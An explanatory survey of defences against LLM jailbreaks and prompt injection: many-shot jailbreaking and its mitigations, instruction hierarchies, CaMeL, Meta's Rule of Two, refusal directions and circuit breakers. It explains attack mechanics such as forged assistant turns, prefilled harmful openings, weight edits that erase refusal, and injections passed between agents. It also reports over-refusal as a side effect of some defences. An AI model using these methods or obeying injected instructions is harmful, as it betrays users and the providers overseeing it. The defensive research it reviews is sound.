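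Signing still makes the attacker's job harder. Forging an answer takes almost no effort, and output filters never check it because the model didn't write it. If the attacker has to escalate through a real conversation instead, the provider's filters can inspect every answer, and blocked attempts can count towards a ban.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, which exploits the very long prompts that modern models accept. The prompt contains many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the attacker's real request. With enough examples, the model continues the pattern and answers that request too. The attack worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta.

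The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If a user lists some English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next word without further instructions. A defence that weakened this ability would also make the model worse at many ordinary tasks.

The original researchers found that the attack strengthens with the number of examples according to a power law. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same pattern in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The law describes how improbable a particular harmful answer is for the model. Let *L* be the average of −log *p* over the answer's tokens, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. With *n* examples in the prompt,

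*L*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−*α*).

Here *C* is the value of *L* with one example, and *α* determines how quickly *L* falls as examples are added. If *C* were 2 and *α* were 0.25, one example would give *L* = 2, so the typical probability of each token would be e^(−2), or about 14%. With 16 examples, *L* would fall to 1 and the probability would rise to 37%. With 256 examples, *L* would be 0.5 and the probability 61%.

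A defence that only raises *C* makes the attacker use more examples. In this illustration, doubling *C* would mean the attacker needed 16 times as many examples for the same effect. A program can easily generate them if the model accepts a long enough prompt. If a defence reduced *α* to zero, extra examples would not help the attacker. Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning and cleaning the prompt raised *C* but left *α* unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery, the second of whom had also worked on the original study, got better results.

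### Shorter or cleaner prompts

A provider can limit the number of examples by shrinking the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once, but the window would have to be very small. Ackerman and Panickssery's attack already worked well on a model with a window of 8,192 tokens, enough for about 49 harmful exchanges. Claude Fable 5.1, by comparison, has a window of a million tokens. With only four examples, their attack made the model they tested insult the user 42% of the time. A window small enough to stop the attack would also rule out long documents, large programs and many normal conversations.

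Cleaning the prompt is much less disruptive. The provider strips role markers from the user's text, so invented exchanges can't carry the same markers as real turns. A signed history would have a similar effect, because an attacker who couldn't submit false assistant turns would have to put the invented exchanges inside a user message.

Ackerman and Panickssery simulated cleaning by replacing the real markers with made-up ones, as an attacker might. They ran 100 attacks on each of four sets of requests, with 28 examples per prompt in the third set and 48 in the others. They used two language models to judge the answers. The table shows the share of attacks that produced an inappropriate answer, with a range where the two models' judgments differed.

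| Requests | No defence | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

Cleaning worked very well against harmful questions but did not prevent most of the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that it worked partly because a small model may not recognise unfamiliar markers as a dialogue. A more capable model might follow the pattern anyway, which could help explain why Anil and colleagues found cleaning less effective.

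### Training on the attack

Fine-tuning leaves the examples in the prompt and changes how the model responds to them. Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant refusing or replying politely. Half of these attacks used made-up markers, which the researchers think is why their training reduced *α* when earlier attempts had not. The rest of the training set was ordinary conversations and some number puzzles, which they included to preserve in-context learning.

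After fine-tuning, extra examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely on three of the four sets. On the first set of harmful questions, they still raised its likelihood, but more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work on that set at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the context window they used but only about 3% of Fable 5.1's. The estimate is a long extrapolation from one small model, so it is weak evidence of where a current model would fail, but a developer would need to test much longer prompts. The researchers suggest that training on longer attacks might be enough to defend against them.

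In a test of in-context learning, the fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original when given between 1 and 64 examples of digits labelled odd or even, with no instructions. It also refused fewer harmless requests. In long, harmless conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's only 18% to 23%. This preference seems to be about style, since the judges rated the two models' replies as equally appropriate when they saw them separately.

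The researchers also tried adjusting the model's activations to help it tell its own turns from the user's, but this did more damage. Adjustments strong enough to stop the attack also disrupted ordinary in-context learning, and weaker ones didn't stop it.

### One safe example at the end

Chen and colleagues tried to counteract the harmful examples with a single safe one. Their defence, SafeEnd, ends every prompt with the same short exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant refuses. The defence doesn't need to recognise an attack, and a provider can use it without retraining the model.

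The idea comes from their account of why the attack works. They took a fixed harmful request and measured the model's activations as they increased the number of harmful examples from 1 to 16. The activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues argue that each example has roughly the effect of a small training step on harmful data, and that a safe example acts as a step in the opposite direction:

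total shift ≈ shift from harmful examples + shift from the safe example.

This is an approximation, and it doesn't prove that one safe example can outweigh hundreds of harmful ones. In models like Llama, later text can't change the activations of earlier text, so the safe example must work by influencing the answer that follows it, not by changing how the model processed the request.

The measured effect was large. The table gives the attack success rates on requests from HarmBench.

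| Model | Many-shot, no defence | Many-shot, SafeEnd | Crescendo, no defence | Crescendo, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0% |

On Llama, the safe example worked best at the end of the prompt. The many-shot attack succeeded 58% of the time when the example came at the start and 42.5% when it came in the middle. With the example at the end, the success rate stayed at about 4% or less as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256.

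SafeEnd added about 0.05 seconds per request on Llama and lowered its average score on seven general and long-document tests from 33.9 to 33.6. It barely changed how often Llama refused harmless requests, but Qwen's refusal rate doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% on one of two test sets. None of these tests directly measures how well a model learns a new task from many examples, so the harm to in-context learning is less certain than the harm to fine-tuning.

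Chen and colleagues say that their main results used 32 harmful examples, but elsewhere they report an attack success rate of only 22% for undefended Qwen at that number, and 39.5% for longer attacks. The improvement at 32 examples may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. The judge, Llama Guard 3, checks for unsafe content, so a harmless reply that ignored the question would also count as a blocked attack.

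All the attacks in the study were older than SafeEnd, and Chen and colleagues leave tests against more adaptive attackers to future work. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break defences with similarly low reported success rates, so the zero rates for Crescendo need such a test before a provider relies on them. SafeEnd also depends on the provider controlling the end of the prompt, so someone running an open model can leave the safe example out.

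## Ranking instructions by their source, in training and in code

A signed history establishes who wrote each part of a conversation, but the model must still give each part the right amount of authority. An assistant that manages email, for example, should obey its user and not every stranger who writes in. Training the model to rank instructions by their source helps against both jailbreaks and prompt injections, but every attack still has some chance of succeeding. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, instead puts the model inside ordinary software that limits what untrusted text can affect. This can rule out whole classes of prompt injection, but it does not protect against a dishonest user.

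### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, argued that many attacks work because models give a developer's system message the same priority as text from users and strangers. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Their ranking puts the system message first, then the user's messages, then the model's own earlier outputs, and finally the outputs of tools, such as web pages. OpenAI has since added a level for the developers who build on its models. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the main levels as

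system > developer > user > tool.

For example, a developer may tell a maths tutor to help students without giving away answers. If a student asks for just the answer, the tutor should offer a first step instead.

A lower-ranked instruction still counts if it doesn't conflict with a higher one. A bot that sells cars should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for $1. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Start with the set *B*₀ of all possible responses and work down the ranking. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, then

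*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets have at least one response in common, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

In one example, the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for a definition of it. The model should follow both instructions by defining the word without using it. If the user insists on an answer that begins with "pixel", no response can satisfy both, and the model should ignore the user's instruction.

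### Teaching a model the ranking

To teach a model to follow compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and put the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. They trained the model to respond as it would have if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it had no other way to proceed.

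They treated every instruction on a web page as a conflict. For these examples, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write prompt injections that fooled the first.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material and compared it with a version that had similar training without the hierarchy. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack excluded from the training, including jailbreaks. The model refused more harmless requests on two tests, one with innocent questions about the system message and one with permitted requests worded like jailbreaks. The researchers had designed both tests to provoke such mistakes and didn't expect a noticeable effect in ordinary use. They also thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

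Training like this can easily teach a model to refuse harmless requests. A model that refuses whenever it sees a password does well on tests of keeping passwords secret, but it cannot help someone who has forgotten theirs. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. When they left these tasks out, the model's average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its helpfulness score on safety evaluations fell from 77% to 61%.

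Their other tasks were simple enough for a short Python program to grade, so the model couldn't score well by fooling a judge. During training, an attacking model wrote the conflicting messages, tried each one on the current version of the model and revised it after seeing whether it worked.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way and raised its average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on an internal set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. The training had little effect on the model's science and mathematics scores, but in ordinary chats its win rate against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%.

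### How reliably models follow it

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some, a user asked for something the system message forbade. In others, a tool returned text containing an instruction the user hadn't given. The table shows how often selected models upheld the higher-ranked requirement.

| Model | System over user | User over tool |
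|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Most models did worse when the conflicting instruction came from a tool, as it does in a prompt injection. Grok 4.20 resisted conflicting instructions from users about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, but was far more likely to follow those in a web page or an email. A detailed warning about prompt injection in the system message raised the average for tool conflicts from 63.4% to 76.2%, but Qwen stayed between 5% and 6%.

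The models protected private data and refused unauthorised actions more reliably than they kept injected text from changing their answers. They upheld restrictions on disclosure 80.3% of the time, but resisted injected instructions to misreport a tool's output only 45.4% of the time. An assistant may therefore refuse to forward a user's emails but still misreport their contents to the user.

Claude Opus 4.6 got its perfect score on a fixed set of injections that nobody had adapted to it. Guo and colleagues gave their trained model a harder test by paying 127 people to attack it and letting them refine their messages. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained version. Having a second copy of the model check the answers reduced this to 7.1%. The researchers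 also trained an attacking model against a frozen copy of the defended one. Its success rate started low and rose gradually throughout training, though more slowly when the answers were checked in the same way.

More levels make the ranking harder to follow even when nobody is attacking. A coding assistant may receive rules from a company, a team and a project, all within one role. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks with up to 12 levels of priority, with each instruction labelled by level. Even the best models completed fewer than half of the tasks correctly. The standard was strict, since breaking one instruction counted as failure, and code also had to work. But changing only how the labels were written lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%, which suggests that the models weren't applying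 a general rule about priority.

### Why training doesn't create a barrier

Because a model reads everything in one stream, training can make it much more likely to follow the system message but can't cut off the influence of a web page. The model couldn't summarise the page without being influenced by it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models internally giving a user's request so much weight that it outweighs the system message. Ye and colleagues found a related problem in their experiments on role confusion, where the style of a passage mattered more than its marker.

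The model also has to work out what counts as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same message can be data in one context and an instruction in another. If a user wants a summary of an email that asks for project details, the model only has to report the request, but if the user tells it to deal with the email, it has to decide whether to act on the request. A rule to ignore everything in emails would prevent injections through email but make the model much less useful.

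In Guo and colleagues' tests, human attackers succeeded on about 0.4% of attempts against the trained model. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker using prompt injection can spread those attempts over 100 people's inboxes, so no single user would see anything unusual.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, assumes that an injection will sometimes fool a model and limits the damage when it does. It builds on a design that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 and describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The design uses a privileged language model that decides which tools to use but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined one that reads untrusted text but can't use any tools.

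Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to send the company's salary file to a stranger. In an ordinary assistant, the model that reads the email can also send files, so if it takes the instruction for the user's, the stranger gets the salaries. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request, and nothing else from the user's accounts, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model summarise it and shows the summary to the user.
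2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it as a variable. The privileged model doesn't see what the variable contains.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a summary, which the interpreter stores as another variable.
4. The interpreter shows the summary to the user.

Even if the quarantined model follows the hidden instruction, it can only return a strange summary. The program has no step that sends a file, and nothing in the email can add such a step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which sequences of actions are possible.

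An email can still influence which of those sequences runs. If the program says to accept an invitation when the user is free and decline it otherwise, a false calendar entry could cause the wrong reply, but it couldn't make the program delete the calendar.

### Tracking where data came from

Keeping the plan away from untrusted text isn't enough when the user's request itself involves sending something. Suppose the user says, "Priya has emailed to ask for a file. Send it to the address she gives." The privileged model might write this program:

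```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Priya")
name = quarantined_model("Which file does she want?", email)
address = quarantined_model("Where should it go?", email)
file = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

If an attacker has broken into Priya's account, they may use the email to request the salary file and give a stranger's address. The program then does what the user requested, but uses the attacker's file name and address. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness in Willison's original design.

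CaMeL adds information-flow tracking, in which the interpreter records how each value depends on earlier ones. Each value carries tags for where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Here the address came from an email by way of the quarantined model, so the interpreter tags it as untrusted. The salary file's tag might list the user and two colleagues in human resources as permitted readers.

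Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tags and allows or denies the call. A policy for email might allow a file to be sent only to people who already have permission to read it. The stranger doesn't have permission to read the salary file, so the interpreter stops the call or asks the user to approve it. This decision doesn't depend on whether Priya's email looks suspicious, so rewording the email makes no difference.

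The tags have to survive whatever the program does with the data, or an attacker could lose them by having a value copied or combined. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, uses four levels of origin, which run from trusted through user and untrusted to output from the quarantined model. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted of their levels:

level(*v*) = max(level(*v*₁), …, level(*v*ₖ)), where a higher level means less trust.

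If a program adds a trusted fee to a sum it found in an email, the total is untrusted because the sum is. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an example policy that would block a payment if either the amount or the recipient came from an untrusted source.

### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a standard set of tests for prompt injection, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 cases that pair a task with an attack. The tasks involve office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the tests for systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each, without CaMeL, with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and with an extended version called multi-CaMeL. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

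| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

CaMeL made a large difference to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so these tests can't show whether CaMeL makes GPT-5.5 safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the set, since large tests with adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model. The main reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is therefore its design, which should keep injected text from adding actions however well an attacker adapts.

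The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so the table shows only the protection gained by keeping untrusted text away from the plan. Policies would add protection against attacks like the one that changes an address.

When CaMeL ran on individual agents, all the attacks that got past it exploited the way one agent gives instructions to another. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. One agent read the applications from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never obeyed this instruction, but it copied the summary into its message to a third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the whole message as coming from its user, so it sent the summary to both Julie and the outside address.

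Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but untrusted text had become a trusted instruction as it passed between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any such system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, if the agents are flexible enough to include a tool's result in an instruction. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by giving each message two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model can refer to the data by name but can't read it, much as a parameterised query keeps a user's text separate from a database command.

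### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL also stops agents from doing some of the work their users want. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL on the original AgentDojo tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. In *AgentSys* (2026), which used the small model GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL again stopped every attack, but the agent completed about 30% of harmless tasks, less than half the undefended agent's rate.

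Much of the difficulty arises because CaMeL's privileged model has to write the program before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can open a spreadsheet, find the dates in the third column and continue. The privileged model needs the column layout in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of what each tool returns. The design is also hardly suited to requests such as "do the tasks in my manager's email", where the instructions are in text that the privileged model isn't allowed to read.

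Stronger models seem to cope better with these restrictions. On the industrial tasks in AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest. A loss of 13 or 14 points may be acceptable for an agent that makes bank transfers, but it is a lot for one that sorts newsletters.

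### False summaries and dishonest users

CaMeL controls which actions the agent takes and where data goes, but it doesn't check whether the data is true. An email that can't get the salary file sent can still make the quarantined model output that a meeting has moved to Thursday when it hasn't. The user can then miss the meeting without any policy being broken. The program can also put the wrong day in a calendar.

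Agents that operate a computer through its screen are especially vulnerable to false data because they choose where to click based on what they see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL's design to such agents and adds checks on what the screen shows. A fake cookie banner still fooled the system, as did an attack that altered some of the screen's pixels. Neither attack changed the plan, but both let the attacker influence what its steps did. The added checks relied on models' judgement, and stricter checks also blocked more legitimate work.

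CaMeL also assumes that the user is honest. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request, which is trusted input, so someone who asks for a nerve agent recipe doesn't have to get past the interpreter. The privileged model may refuse because of its safety training, but CaMeL adds no protection against such requests. Verifying a user's identity can help decide whom to trust, but it doesn't give CaMeL a way to judge a trusted user's requests. The instruction hierarchy is less reliable, but it covers this case because it ranks the system message above the user. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, their training reduced unsafe responses from 6.6% to 0.7%.

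The guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking information correctly, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of information flow in agents, identifies two gaps in this tracking. The first arises when a program skips a branch. Suppose it sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a private record mentions an illness. If the record doesn't mention one, the variable stays at "no" and doesn't pick up the record's tag, even though its value now reveals that the record mentions no illness. The second gap arises because the interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that retries failed programs, and CaMeL doesn't track information that passes through this loop. Programmers can fix such faults, but until they do, the protection is weaker than intended.

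### Who writes the policies

Somebody has to decide which data may go where, and update those decisions as colleagues join and projects end. Policies that are too loose let the stranger get the file, but overly strict ones make the assistant ask for approval so often that users may click "yes" without reading the question. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about policies. He hopes that good default settings and a clear interface will spare them most of that effort.

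Some sensible rules are also hard to express in CaMeL, because its policies check one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's rule that an agent must resolve or pass on every incident ticket before it finishes. An agent breaks this rule by leaving a ticket unhandled, so no single call violates it. CaMeLoT maps the program's possible paths and checks them against such rules before any tool runs. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

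### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can get part of CaMeL's protection without building an interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A. It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B. It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C. It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The list resembles the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication that Willison warns against in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Meta's third property is broader because it also covers an agent that deletes files or makes purchases without sending any data out.

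An email assistant that reads incoming mail (A), searches the inbox (B) and sends replies (C) has all three properties. An attacker can send it an email that tells it to collect private messages and forward them. The developer could prevent this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. Cutting off its access to private data would remove B, but few people would want an email assistant without that access. The developer could also restrict C by allowing messages only to trusted recipients, or by requiring the user to approve each draft. Each of these measures breaks the attack without requiring the model to recognise the malicious email.

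If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent shouldn't work on its own. A person should approve its actions, or the developer should find another reliable way to check them. An agent may also change its properties during a session. For example, it could research a subject on the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The order matters because an instruction planted in a web page may still be in the agent's context when it reaches the private data.

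The rule is much coarser than CaMeL. It might require approval for every email an assistant sends, whereas CaMeL could let a lunch invitation through and block the salary file. But a developer can apply the rule to an existing agent in an afternoon by listing the agent's tools, and it needs no tags or special programming language. Meta acknowledges that users may approve actions blindly and that the rule doesn't suit agents that run unsupervised in the background. The rule also doesn't cover false statements in the agent's answers.

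The rule can protect a company from its own users if the company treats their messages as untrustworthy. A shop's bot has all three properties if it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The shop can restrict C by leaving the refund decision to the checkout software, as with the discount code. But when the answer itself is harmful, there is no property to remove. A chatbot with no tools and no private data satisfies the rule even if it will explain how to make a nerve agent.

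## Circuit breakers and other changes to the model's internal state

Filters meant to stop a model from writing harmful answers can miss a reworded request, so some researchers work on the model's activations instead. If a cipher, a role-play and a string of gibberish all succeed by bringing the model into a similar internal state, a developer can change what the model does in that state, however the prompt is worded. Experiments on open models support part of this idea. The best-known defence built on it, circuit breakers, cut the success rate of known attacks by about 90% in its first tests, but human testers and adaptive attackers have since got past it.

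### One direction for refusal

One can picture a model's activations at one token and layer as an arrow in a space with up to several thousand dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and took the difference:

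*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

They calculated *r* at many layers and positions and kept the version that controlled refusal best. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing the part of the activations along *r* largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions. Adding *r* made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

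Someone who has a model's weights can make the erasure permanent. On one test set, this raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 7B answered from 7% to 79%. After the same change, Llama 2 7B answered 23% with its usual system prompt and 80% without it. Chat users can't edit the weights, but some prompts seem to have roughly the same effect. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, which are strings of gibberish added to the end of a prompt, suppress the same direction.

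Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and finds a distinct direction for each. Adding any of these directions had much the same effect, but erasing them left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal. A jailbroken model may therefore still represent a request as harmful while it complies, and a defence could act on that representation after refusal has failed.

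Different jailbreaks also affect a model's activations differently. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods. They trained small classifiers to predict from a model's activations at the end of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. On kinds of attack included in training, the classifiers were right at least 70% of the time for all five models tested and over 80% for three. On kinds left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many classifiers did worse than guessing.

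These measurements stop at the end of the prompt. Attacks that work in different ways might still lead to similar internal states once the model is writing a harmful answer, and circuit breakers target those later states.

### Safety training in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied how refusals begin. Llama 2 7B Chat started its answers to 96.1% of harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model trained on ordinary text already tends to continue a refusal as a refusal, so safety training can produce good test results by changing little more than the opening of an answer.

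The researchers checked whether it does this by comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to each token of a harmful answer. The versions differed far more on the first few tokens than on later ones. The probability of a harmful answer with tokens *h*₁ to *h*ₙ is

*P*(*h*₁) × *P*(*h*₂, …, *h*ₙ | *h*₁).

Training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. If an attack then gets the model past the first token, the rest of the harmful answer may be as likely as it was before training.

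When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model gave harmful content for 42.1% of requests. They attribute this to how developers train models, because people who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't teach the model to do this either, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from.

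Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the refusal followed the request directly. In the other half, it followed the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, with *k* chosen at random between 1 and 100, so the text often switched to a refusal in the middle of a sentence. They also included harmless requests with the model's original answers, to keep it useful. The training minimised the average of

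0.2 × [−log *P*(refusal | harmful request, first *k* harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × [−log *P*(original answer | harmless request)].

The table shows the share of 330 harmful requests for which each attack worked.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

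The new training made the model only slightly less useful. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training worked best against the attack it most resembled, and suffixes still succeeded on almost one request in five.

The model also remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples. For companies that let customers fine-tune their models, Qi and colleagues tested another remedy, limiting how far fine-tuning can change the probabilities of the first five tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, but with the limit the share rose only to 4.6%. A company can enforce this limit on its own servers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune without it.

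Two later papers deal with the rest of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes taking the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and inserting it into a partly written answer. Activations at this marker separated harmful from harmless answers much more clearly than activations at the answer's own tokens did, and the separation grew as the answer got longer. Even late in a harmful answer, a model's activations may therefore contain the information needed to stop, even if its training doesn't make it stop.

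### How circuit breakers work

Qi and colleagues trained the model to return to a refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make the model's harmful internal state useless for writing the rest of the answer. They named the method after the device that cuts the power when a circuit overloads.

Training uses two sets of examples. The circuit breaker set contains harmful text. A model that refuses well may never enter the harmful state if the text includes the request, so the researchers often removed the request and kept only the harmful answer. The retain set contains text the model should process as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama 3, the researchers added refusals to this set so that the model could still refuse politely.

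They froze one copy of the model and trained another. Each copy reads the same text, and the software compares their activations at chosen layers, which for Llama 3 were layers 10 and 20. Call the frozen copy's activations *h*_old and the trained copy's *h*_new. For harmful text, the loss that training tries to reduce is

*L*_harmful = ReLU(cos(*h*_new, *h*_old)).

The cosine is 0 when the two arrows are at right angles, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the loss doesn't push the arrows past a right angle. Suppose each arrow has two numbers instead of thousands, and *h*_old is (1, 0). The loss is then 0.6 if *h*_new is (0.6, 0.8) and zero if *h*_new is (0, 1).

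For text in the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two arrows:

*L*_retain = ‖*h*_new − *h*_old‖.

Any change to these activations raises the loss, so training tends to leave them alone. The full loss at step *t* of *T* is

*L* = *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*) × *L*_harmful + *α*(*t*/2*T*) × *L*_retain,

where *α* is a constant. All the weight is on changing the harmful states at first, and by the end the two parts have equal weight.

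The original model's later layers could turn its harmful activations into coherent instructions. In the trained copy, activations at right angles to the old ones tend to produce gibberish. In one test, the activations changed sharply from layer 10 onwards while the model was still reading a harmful opening supplied to it. The training set doesn't need jailbreak prompts because the method targets harmful answers rather than the prompts that elicit them.

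### The first results

Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to two open models. The upper rows of the table give the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked, and the last two rows measure general ability.

| Test | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
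| PAIR (automated rewording) | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Harmful opening supplied | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Edited input vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of all ten attack settings | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
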